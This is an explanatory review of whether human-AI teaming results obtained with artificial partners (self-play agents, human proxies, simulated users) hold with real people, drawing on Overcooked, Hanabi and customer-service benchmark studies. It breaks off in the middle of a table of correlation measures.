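# Do results with artificial partners hold for real people in human-AI teams?

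## How AI teammates are tested without people, and what transfer means

A human-AI team consists of a person and an AI system that work on one task and share its result. The AI teammate may be the second cook in a video game, or a customer-service agent that works with a passenger to change a flight. How well it performs depends on its partner, so every test needs one. Developers usually begin with an artificial partner, which is any program that takes the human's place when an AI teammate is trained or tested. A study in which every team member is a program is an agent-only simulation. Transfer is the degree to which a result found with artificial partners also holds with real people.

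### Why developers start with programs

Training alone takes too many games for people to serve as the partners. Most game-playing AI teammates learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays, receives a score, and shifts toward the actions that raised it. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed a limit of 100 million turns for training runs meant to use little data. That is roughly 1.5 million games, since two-player games between people last about 65 turns in the records released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). If a game takes ten minutes, which is a guess, one person would need 29 years of nonstop play. The simulator needs about 0.1 milliseconds a turn, and Bard and colleagues trained some of their agents for 20 billion turns.

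Testing takes far fewer games than training, but it is hard to do with people too, because recruitment is slow and players tire. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ran 10,000 games of Hanabi for every pairing of their agents. In their test with people, 20 members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, 40 games in all. Bard and colleagues noticed that people in online Hanabi rooms often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any record of their play.

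Researchers can't repeat a test with people exactly, because a person is a different partner after playing five games. Programs stay the same from one test to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their artificial partners on a server, where each new agent plays 1,000 games with them, and describe these partners as "robust, cheap and reproducible".

### Five kinds of artificial partner

Artificial partners differ in how closely their makers try to imitate a person. They are ordered below from least to most by what their makers intended, so a partner that talks like a customer may still be a poor predictor of what customers do.

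The most basic test partner is a copy of the agent itself. Training or playing with a copy is called self-play, and it has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use a small example to explain why this success may not extend to teamwork. An agent makes a move and a person replies. When the person is an opponent, the agent plans for the most damaging reply, so a mistake by the person can only raise the agent's score, in this case from the 3 points it planned for to 7. When the person is a teammate, the agent plans for a perfect reply and chooses the move that could earn 8 points, but the person replies wrongly and both end up with 1.

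A stricter test, which researchers call cross-play, pairs the agent with separately trained agents it has not encountered. They use it to measure zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practicing together first. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes zero-shot coordination as a key benchmark for human-AI coordination, and is one of many papers in which the partners are themselves programs.

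Cross-play exposes conventions, which are arbitrary shared habits that work only if both partners know them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other in self-play. The robots in each training run settle at random on swerving left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

Hu and colleagues use a simple game to show that an agent with a better self-play score can be a much worse partner for a stranger. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1.0 every time. Two strangers who both aim for a 1-point lever match about once in nine tries, for an average score of 0.11. If both instead pick the 0.9-point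 lever because it is the only one they can single out, they score 0.9.

Cross-play scores also depend on who the strangers are. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured one Hanabi agent at 24.2 points out of 25 with its own copy, 23.9 with separately trained agents of the same design, and 13.5 with agents of other designs. (Some of that last drop is the partners' fault, since the pool included a program that moves at random.)

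Human proxies are artificial partners trained on records of human play. They tend to take the actions that people took in similar positions. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen in their cooking game, while Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player games of Hanabi. Proxies are less reliable in positions missing from the records. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck proxy take a random step. Dizdarević and colleagues checked their proxies against human games held back from training, but left the direct test of having people play with the proxies to future work.

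Other developers write human limits down as formulas. A common one treats people as noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, though not always. In its usual form, the probability of an action $a$ with value $Q(a)$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the better option wins. With $\beta = 1$ and two options worth 2 points and 1 point, the modelled person takes the better one 73% of the time; with $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which losses weigh more than gains, belongs to the same family.

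Formulas can also describe limits on human reaction and perception. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, gave the partners in a moon-landing game reaction delays of about 140 to 190 milliseconds and made them unable to detect small changes in speed and tilt. When flying the craft alone, these partners flew more like the 20 people tested than ordinary agents did. They were still about 3.5 times as far from people as people were from one another. Because the sample was so small, the ordering is more certain than the size of the difference.

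A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person whom an AI agent serves or works with. Unlike the other kinds of artificial partner, it can hold a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that developers give it: writing the user's side of the conversation and rating the agent afterwards. Testers choose which model plays the user, and the agent's score may depend on that choice. *MAD-OPD* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer.

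### Three test settings

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built to make coordination hard. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, and the two cannot occupy the same square. The score is the team's total points after 400 steps.

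The five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks collide, and another is divided so that neither cook can finish a soup alone. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on both cooks circling in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people who didn't do this. Researchers still use Overcooked with human players. In the *CooT* (2025) study, each participant played 21 games, one with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens.

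Hanabi has no collisions, but its players have incomplete information. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play.

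Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify every card it needs, so good players also read meaning into the choice of hint. These meanings are conventions, and separately trained agents may not share them. Hu and colleagues found one case in which an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it as "play your second card". A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life gets zero, but Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

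The benchmark tau-bench, short for Tool-Agent-User, tests agents on customer service instead of games. A simulated user plays a customer, following a written instruction such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent must find out what the customer wants, look up and change records with software tools, and obey a company policy that forbids some requests. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a task counts as solved if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

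Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched the benchmark in June 2024 and has kept extending it. *J-tau* (2026) describes a telecom version in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk them through a repair. It also reports that some of the benchmark's tasks are still unsolvable or lack a single correct answer. In March 2026, Sierra released *𝜏³-Bench*, which fixed many faulty tasks and added spoken calls and a simulated bank with 698 internal documents.

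In a later variant, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI system has to build the service agent, which then faces simulated users. The best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of these simulations, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution written by experts. Unusually, Zhou and colleagues put 451 people in the simulated customer's place, across all 165 retail and airline tasks, and kept the agent unchanged.

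### Four senses of transfer

The claim that a result "holds for real people" can be about the level of the score, the ranking of agents, an effect, or how people experience the partner.

The simplest kind of transfer is in level, where an agent scores about as well with people as with artificial partners. One self-play agent in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 23.99 points in Hanabi with a copy of itself but 9.15 with people, so its level did not transfer. That may not matter to a developer choosing one agent to release, as long as the ranking transfers and the best agent in simulation is also the best with people. Simmons and colleagues call cross-play the field's standard proxy for teaming performance, and point out that researchers rarely test its rankings against human play. They plan to do so with 100 participants.

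The effect of a change to an agent has a direction and a size, and the direction can transfer to real people even when the size does not. Carroll and colleagues found that training an agent with a model of human play raised its scores with a human proxy. The training also raised its scores with 60 real players, but by less.

Experience covers whether people trust the agent, can predict it, and would choose it again. Researchers cannot measure any of this with a partner that only returns a score, and the score is a poor substitute. In Siu and colleagues' experiment with 241 people, a team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Simulated users, however, give ratings that researchers can compare with people's ratings.

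An invented case shows how these can come apart. Three agents play the same game, first with artificial partners and then with people.

| Agent | Average score with artificial partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Agent A scores 8 points lower with people than in simulation, while B and C each score 1 point lower, so subtracting the same amount or percentage from every simulated score would not have predicted the real ones. A drops from first place to second, behind B, and C stays last. A developer could therefore use the simulation to rule out the worst agent, but one who used it to choose the best would release A instead of B.

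Suppose C is the plain version, and A and B each add one new training method. A's method adds 10 points in simulation and 3 with people, so the direction of the effect transfers but most of its size does not. B's method adds 5 points in both. A scores 5 points higher than B in simulation but 2 points lower with people, so the difference between them changes sign. The table doesn't show which agent people would rather play with.

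Researchers disagree about how much transfer to expect. Some think artificial partners are a fair guide to what happens with people, provided the partners are varied enough or play enough like humans. Others argue that scores from agent-only tests don't capture what people respond to in a teammate. Still others attribute the difference to people adapting to the agent as they play, which changes the result.

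## The case that well-built artificial partners are a fair guide

Researchers who trust artificial partners blame most bad results on using too few of them, or ones that are too alike. They reason that an agent can work with a new person if it has already practised with a partner that plays in a similar way. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, therefore saw the main problem as producing a diverse enough set of training partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, argue that a program that generates partners is more likely to cover human behaviour than any fixed list of partners.

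Liang and colleagues give each partner a style $z$, which stands for that player's strategy, skill and speed. If an agent $\pi$ averages $V(\pi, z)$ points with partners of style $z$, its average score with people is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[V(\pi, z)\right]$$

where $D$ describes how common each style is among people. Suppose that the agent scores at least 100 points with every style in the pool, and that every person plays in one of those styles. Then it averages at least 100 with people, whatever the mix.

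That guarantee covers the minimum score, not whether the better of two agents in simulation is also better with people, because the pool may contain the right styles in the wrong proportions. Suppose some cooks carry every onion themselves and others pass onions across the counter. Agent X scores 100 with carriers and 0 with passers, while agent Y scores 60 with both. In a pool split evenly between the two styles, X averages 50 and Y averages 60. If nine in ten people are carriers, X averages 90 with people and Y still averages 60.

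Developers use artificial partners both to train agents and to compare them. If training with artificial partners produces agents that work well with people, that is only indirect evidence that artificial partners are also reliable for comparing agents. An agent trained this way may do well with people even if its scores with artificial partners would rank it wrongly against other such agents.

### From copies of people to generated partners

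The most direct way to cover human behaviour is to copy it. In behaviour cloning, researchers train a network on records of human play to predict which action the person took in each state of the game. The network then plays by following its predictions. Carroll and colleagues trained one clone on recorded human games of Overcooked and a second on games they had set aside, so that they could test an agent with a clone it had not practised with. The agent that practised with the first clone scored higher than self-play agents when paired with the second clone and, by a smaller margin, when paired with people.

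Clones are weak partners because small errors add up. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no recorded player did, it has only a 2% chance of finishing a 400-step game without doing so. Each error puts it in a situation its records don't cover, where it is likely to make another.

Strouse and colleagues used no human data in their method, Fictitious Co-Play. They first train several agents in self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They also keep earlier versions of each agent, which play badly, to stand in for less skilled people. They then freeze all these partners and train one new agent, called a "best response", to score as highly as it can with the whole set. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents and three versions of each, for 24 partners.

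In Strouse and colleagues' test with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than self-play agents and an agent trained with a clone of human players. It had already outscored them when paired with unfamiliar artificial partners. At the time this was the best evidence that well-built artificial partners are a fair guide, since the agent was trained without human data and came first with both programs and people.

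However, different starting points don't always produce different players. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, compared populations that differed in starting point, settings and network design, and found that their members behaved alike. If researchers test an agent on partners made in the same way as its training partners, the test partners may be new to the agent but behave much like the ones it trained with.

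GAMMA, the method of Liang and colleagues, replaces the fixed list with a generator. They begin with 100,000 games between agents from an existing population. One network, the encoder, reads a player's game $\tau$ and compresses it into 16 numbers, which are the style $z$. A second network, the decoder, receives $z$ and the player's game so far, and predicts the next action $a_t$. Training the two together means maximising

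$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the encoder's distribution over styles, $q(z \mid \tau)$, close to a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions, so that a random draw from the curve usually decodes into a sensible player.

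For every training game, the researchers draw a new $z$, and the decoder plays as that partner until the game ends. A draw that falls between two known players produces a partner with a mix of their habits. The agent itself learns from the team's score through reinforcement learning, rather than by imitating anyone.

Another version, GAMMA-HA (for human-adaptive), uses a small number of human games. The researchers encode these games, find the average style, and draw training partners from around it. They also retrain the decoder on the human games. In the onion example, this moves the mix of carriers and passers closer to the mix among human players.

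### GAMMA with a proxy and with people

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online, in one-minute games set in two demanding kitchens. Counter Circuit is a ring around a long counter, and the cooks can pass ingredients over it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot.

In each of four pairs, the agents differed only in whether they trained directly with a set of partners or with a GAMMA generator built from the same data. The sets came from Fictitious Co-Play; MEP, which rewards a population for varied actions; CoMeDi, which searches for agents that score badly with one another; and clones of human players. The average scores with people were as follows.

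| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Clones of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

For the three simulated populations, tests with a human proxy had predicted the direction of every change. GAMMA had matched or beaten direct training in all six kitchens tried, and its lead was largest in the two that people later played. With people it raised the score in all six comparisons, and five of the six gains were too large to put down to chance. The exception was MEP in Counter Circuit. (Players also improved from round to round, but they met the agents in random order.)

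CoMeDi's failure in the second kitchen fits the argument about coverage. Its population never learned to make tomato soup, and neither did a generator trained on that population. The agents trained with each did badly with people, who could choose to make tomato soup.

For agents trained on human records, scores with a human proxy were a poor guide to scores with people. GAMMA-HA scored highest with people in both kitchens, at 91.1 and 93.1, while the agent trained directly with a clone scored 53.5 in Counter Circuit. When both played with a held-out human proxy, GAMMA-HA scored no higher than the clone-trained agent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the clone-trained agent learning to exploit habits that clones share, which also helps it with a second clone. GAMMA-HA did score higher than the clone-trained agent with held-out self-play agents, which were not designed to resemble people.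 A human-like test partner may be less informative than a crude one if it shares its faults with the training partner.

GAMMA-HA's lead is also smaller than the 60% and 43% gains over the strongest rivals reported in the paper's text. Calculated from the table of scores, its lead is 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in the other kitchen, and the 9% lead could be chance.

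These results also contradict the 2021 finding by Strouse and colleagues that Fictitious Co-Play works better with people than training with a clone. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the clone-trained agent scored twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit and more than twice as much in the other kitchen. The two teams built their agents separately and used different settings. Since two studies with people can produce such different results about which method is better, some of the difference between results from simulations and results with people is probably ordinary variation between studies.

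### Two later tests of new agents

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends GAMMA's idea in an agent called TALENTS. The researchers sort the generated styles into clusters and train the agent to respond differently to each. During a game, the agent compares the partner's actions with those each cluster predicts, and plays as if the partner belonged to the best match. It never rules a cluster out entirely, so it can change its guess if the partner changes strategy. When the researchers swapped partners halfway through a simulated game, a version without this safeguard kept its first guess and lost points.

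A longer paper on the same agent, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), compares the agent with GAMMA and with a plain best response to the population. The test partners were 12 unfamiliar programs with built-in preferences, such as favoring one kitchen task over another. These are the average scores when the training population also consisted of such programs.

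| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response | Also tried with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 | Yes |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 | Yes |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 | No |

The researchers then had 119 people play a four-minute round with each of the three agents in one kitchen. They slowed the agents down because the game allows ten actions a second and people manage three or four. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both rivals, so the overall winner was the same as in simulation.

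Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, would have been the more revealing test. In simulation, the plain best response won there whichever population the agents had trained with. If it had also won with people, the simulation would have predicted an exception as well as the general rule. But the main analysis pools the three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether the plain best response won with people in this one.

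The simulated rankings below first place also differed between Li and colleagues' two papers, which report the same 119-person study but different simulations. In the shorter paper, GAMMA averaged 454 points in the ring kitchen and the plain best response averaged 90. In the longer paper, the plain best response scored higher than GAMMA in that kitchen when averaged over the three training populations.

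Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their method, CECP, first trains a population in self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each agent. A new agent then trains with this population across many kitchens. This agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner.

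Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with earlier methods by measuring cross-play between separately trained agents of each method, then pairing the agents with human proxies, and finally pairing them with 73 people in Counter Circuit and a smaller ring-shaped kitchen, Coordination Ring. Each person played six games of 200 steps, one with each agent. CECP came first in all three tests, even though most of the other methods had trained in the kitchens used and it had not.

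Agreement between the three tests is better evidence than agreement with a proxy alone, because the proxies and the cross-play partners come from different sources. But the cross-play test is flawed because it pairs each method's agents only with other agents from the same method. Each method therefore faces a different set of unfamiliar partners, and a method whose agents are all alike has an advantage.

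In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the CECP agent's internal state, whether its partner was a program from an early, middle or late stage of training. They then applied the classifier to games with people. The people it labelled as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, but they had not trained the classifier on any human players, so something the agent had learned about skill from half-trained programs also applied to human beginners and experts.

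It is less clear that CECP won because its partners covered more behaviour. In the same positions, CECP's partners differed least from one another in their actions on average (0.30), and CoMeDi's differed most (0.43). But CECP's two most similar partners differed more than the most similar pair in any other population. Removing the prediction task also lowered cross-play scores, so part of the advantage came from the agent's design.

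### Whether the whole order agrees

A developer who compares several agents needs the full ranking, not just the winner. Wang and colleagues set out to build artificial partners that would rank agents in the same order as people do, and published both rankings for five agents.

They first train up to 194 candidate partners with different preferences, by adding rewards or penalties for events such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in the pot. The ordinary game score still counts, so that no candidate sabotages the team. They also train an ideal teammate for each candidate. Partners that behave differently can still require the same response from a teammate, so they keep the 20 or 30 partners whose ideal teammates differ most, including some partners at about half their full skill. An agent's result with a partner is its score divided by the ideal teammate's score. If the best possible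 teammate earns 80 points with a clumsy partner, an agent that earns 60 gets 0.75.

For the human ranking, 145 people each played with seven agents in two kitchens. The published comparison covers five of the agents: self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), MEP, HSP and COLE. HSP trains with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE adds partners to its population generation by generation. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

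| Kitchen | Partners | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | MEP | FCP | HSP | COLE | Self-play | |
| Coordination Ring | Programs with preferences | MEP | HSP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxies | MEP | HSP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | MEP | COLE | FCP | HSP | Self-play | 0.70 |
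| Counter Circuit | People | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | |
| Counter Circuit | Programs with preferences | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxies | MEP | FCP | HSP | COLE | Self-play | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | COLE | FCP | MEP | HSP | Self-play | 0.10 |

The full ranking matches in one of the six comparisons, and the winner matches in four. In Counter Circuit, a developer who relied on human proxies would have released MEP, which people ranked third. One who relied on self-play agents would have released COLE, which people ranked fourth.

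Every kind of partner put the self-play agent last, and that easy call raises all the correlations. Without it, the figure for human proxies in Counter Circuit falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the one for self-play agents from 0.10 to −0.80. (With four or five agents, swapping one pair moves the figure a good deal.)

Wang and colleagues' own partners do best, but they may be biased towards HSP, which trains with partners made in nearly the same way. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher with these partners than with people. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with people too, so bias can't fully explain its rank there. On this evidence, tests with artificial partners can reliably identify a bad agent, but their ranking of good agents depends on how the partners were built.

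### Human models that can also do the task

Clones act like people but often fail at the task, and agents trained only for reward succeed at it in ways that people don't. Researchers have combined the two approaches in a building game and in Hanabi.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person is following from what they build and correct.

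To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of a human builder. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models on how well each predicted human actions and how fast it built alone. After ten minutes, people had finished 80% of the house on average. A noisily rational builder trained by reinforcement learning had finished 99%, and the best clone, a model trained to imitate people, had finished 41%. Adding a search that planned ahead and favoured the actions the clone predicted as likely raised the clone's figure to 75%. This hybrid predicted people's actions almost as well as the clone did, and the researchers chose it as the assistant's training partner.

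They then compared the resulting assistant with one trained to imitate a human helper. Working alone, the simulated builder needed 245 actions to place and break blocks. The imitating assistant reduced that by about four and built 3% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant reduced it by 66 and built 26%. But the AssistanceZero assistant had trained with this same simulated builder, so the test favored it.

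The AssistanceZero assistant kept its advantage with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order, alone or with one of three helpers. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Ranking two such unequal assistants correctly is easy, but the result extends the case beyond Overcooked and to a human model built from only 18 recordings.

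For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies in a similar way. They cloned players from their large collection of games, and then let the clones improve by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. In training they minimised

$$(1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

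where $L_{\text{game}}$ falls as the proxy plays better, and the second term grows as its choices depart from the clone's. A larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the clone.

The penalty kept self-play from replacing human conventions with private ones. The finished proxies kept most of the clones' habits but largely lost their main weakness, which was scoring zero. When playing with their own copies, the two clones for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, while the proxies did so in 0.1% or less. In three-player games, the rate fell from about 70% to 0.3%.

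Dizdarević and colleagues tested in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. First, they paired the proxies with the original clones, and the two usually coordinated well. Second, they had the proxies predict moves in human games kept out of training. The proxy's first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 points below the clones, and the person's move was among the proxy's top four choices 95% of the time. Third, they compared the proxies' habits with people's. When a hint was available, people gave one on 47% of turns and the two-player proxies on 45% and 48%.

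All three checks use games between people who knew the same conventions. The records come from one website, where players follow a shared collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions, and two-player teams in the published sample average 23.4 points out of 25. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the collection is large and that players combine its techniques in different ways. But these are still practised players, and a beginner who doesn't know the conventions is a different kind of partner. The checks also don't test how practised players respond to a baffling hint from an AI teammate. The proxies take their partner's earlier moves into account, but they learned to do so from games in which those moves mostly made sense.

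If the proxies are a good guide, training with many artificial partners does not guarantee that an agent will encounter the ways people play. In Hanabi, a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 partners averaged 14.0 points with the two-player proxies. Off-belief learning, a method designed to keep agents from forming arbitrary conventions, reached 21.0 without any human data. Hanabi allows so many conventions that 144 partners may use none of the ones people use.

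### Results that may go unpublished

Most of these human studies come from researchers who were introducing a new agent, and the new agent won in every one of those. A sceptic can object that this would happen even if results with artificial partners often failed to hold for people. Suppose that 20 new methods win in simulation and only ten of them also win with people. If the other ten teams rework their method or give up, readers see only the ten papers in which the simulation result held.

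The objection is strongest for results about which method came first, because researchers have an interest in their own method winning. It is weaker for comparisons among rival methods, but the agreement there is also less consistent, as with the human proxies in Counter Circuit. Wang and colleagues had a different interest, since they were promoting a new set of test partners as an alternative to human proxies. A team with no agent or test of its own to promote would be a better judge of both.

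Some unflattering results have been published. Liang and colleagues reported that, in the tomato kitchen, GAMMA scored lower with people than direct training did when both started from clones. They also reported that a proxy had not identified their best agent. Such results make it less likely that researchers are suppressing all unflattering findings, but they appear in papers whose main result was a success.

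Dizdarević and colleagues require entrants to their challenge to register before getting access to the proxies. Each registration allows a single run, and the result goes on a public leaderboard, so a team can't try repeatedly and publish only its best attempt. The rule covers only games with the proxies, so a team that does well on the leaderboard and then badly with people can still leave out its results with people.

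## The case that agent-only scores miss what people respond to

Critics of agent-only testing argue that programs can score well together by using conventions that people don't share. They also argue that people judge a partner by more than the score, so people may not want to play with an agent even if they score well with it. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from Hanabi.

Early work had already shown the problem with conventions. When Bard and colleagues paired learning agents from separate training runs, the pairs scored just above zero. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 24.0 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.5 with one another.

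### Other-Play and the 2021 experiment

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, relies on the five colours in Hanabi being interchangeable. In each training game, the software shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a card that looks blue to one may look red to the other. A code such as "a blue hint means play your first card" then usually fails, and the agents stop using it. Formally, the agent maximises its average score with relabelled versions of its partner:

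$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, $J$ is the team's expected score, and $\phi$ is drawn at random from $\Phi$, the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. This training can still produce codes that treat all colours alike. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

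In cross-play, the best version of Other-Play averaged 22.1 points and the self-play agent averaged 21.0. With people, Other-Play averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, while the self-play agent averaged 9.15 and lost all three in 85%. Cross-play therefore ranked the two agents correctly but understated the difference between them, which was 1.1 points in cross-play and 6.6 with people.

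How good a score of 15.75 is depends on which people it is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site, while the practised pairs in Dizdarević and colleagues' records average 23.4.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected Other-Play to do well with people. They reasoned that if agents that had never played together could play well, then people who knew the game should also do well with such an agent, and would like it for that reason. Siu, Peña and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021) by comparing Other-Play with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules based on common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing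 which was which.

The team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a difference of one or two points if scores varied as much as in Hu and colleagues' test.

The participants' preferences were much clearer. They favored SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better player. They were split on the eighth, about mental workload. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

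People did not always prefer the agent they scored higher with. Three participants reached a high score of 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play far lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This fits the argument about conventions, since experts rely more on reading meaning into hints. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a similar trend in scores, with two Hanabi agents generally scoring higher with non-experts than with experts. Experts scored highest with other experts, although each group played few games.

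*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with 94 people, who each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The rounds with another person provide a baseline that the 2021 experiment lacked.

### Ten measures and 241 people

In 2025, Siu and colleagues looked for measures that predict how people will rate an agent without needing human players. They collected 13 kinds of Hanabi agent, some in several versions, and had every pair play 125 games. They then calculated ten measures from these games.

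Three of the measures are an agent's average scores when paired with a copy of itself, with separately trained agents of the same design, and with agents of other designs.

Four describe patterns in the agent's moves. The first is the variety of moves, measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x)\ln p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the agent makes move $x$. With 20 possible moves, $H$ is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and about 3 for one that uses every move equally often. The second measure applies the same formula to the 400 possible pairs of a move and a reply. The third, instantaneous coordination, is how much a player's move reveals about the partner's next move. The fourth, context independence, is how consistently a move goes with one meaning whatever the situation. Siu and colleagues expected good Hanabi players to score low on it, because 20 moves have to convey far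 more than 20 meanings.

The last three measures count moves that are obviously good or bad given the agent's information: discarding a card that is certain to be playable, playing one that is certain to fail, and playing one that is certain to succeed.

Siu and colleagues then chose eight agents that differed widely on these measures and tested them with 241 people. Each person played a practice game and then three more games with each of two agents. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. Afterwards they rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability, how well they and the agent understood each other, and how well the team would do in future. The researchers combined these answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

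The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with that rating. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 means 4%. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random and was an outlier on many measures, so the second column excludes it.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
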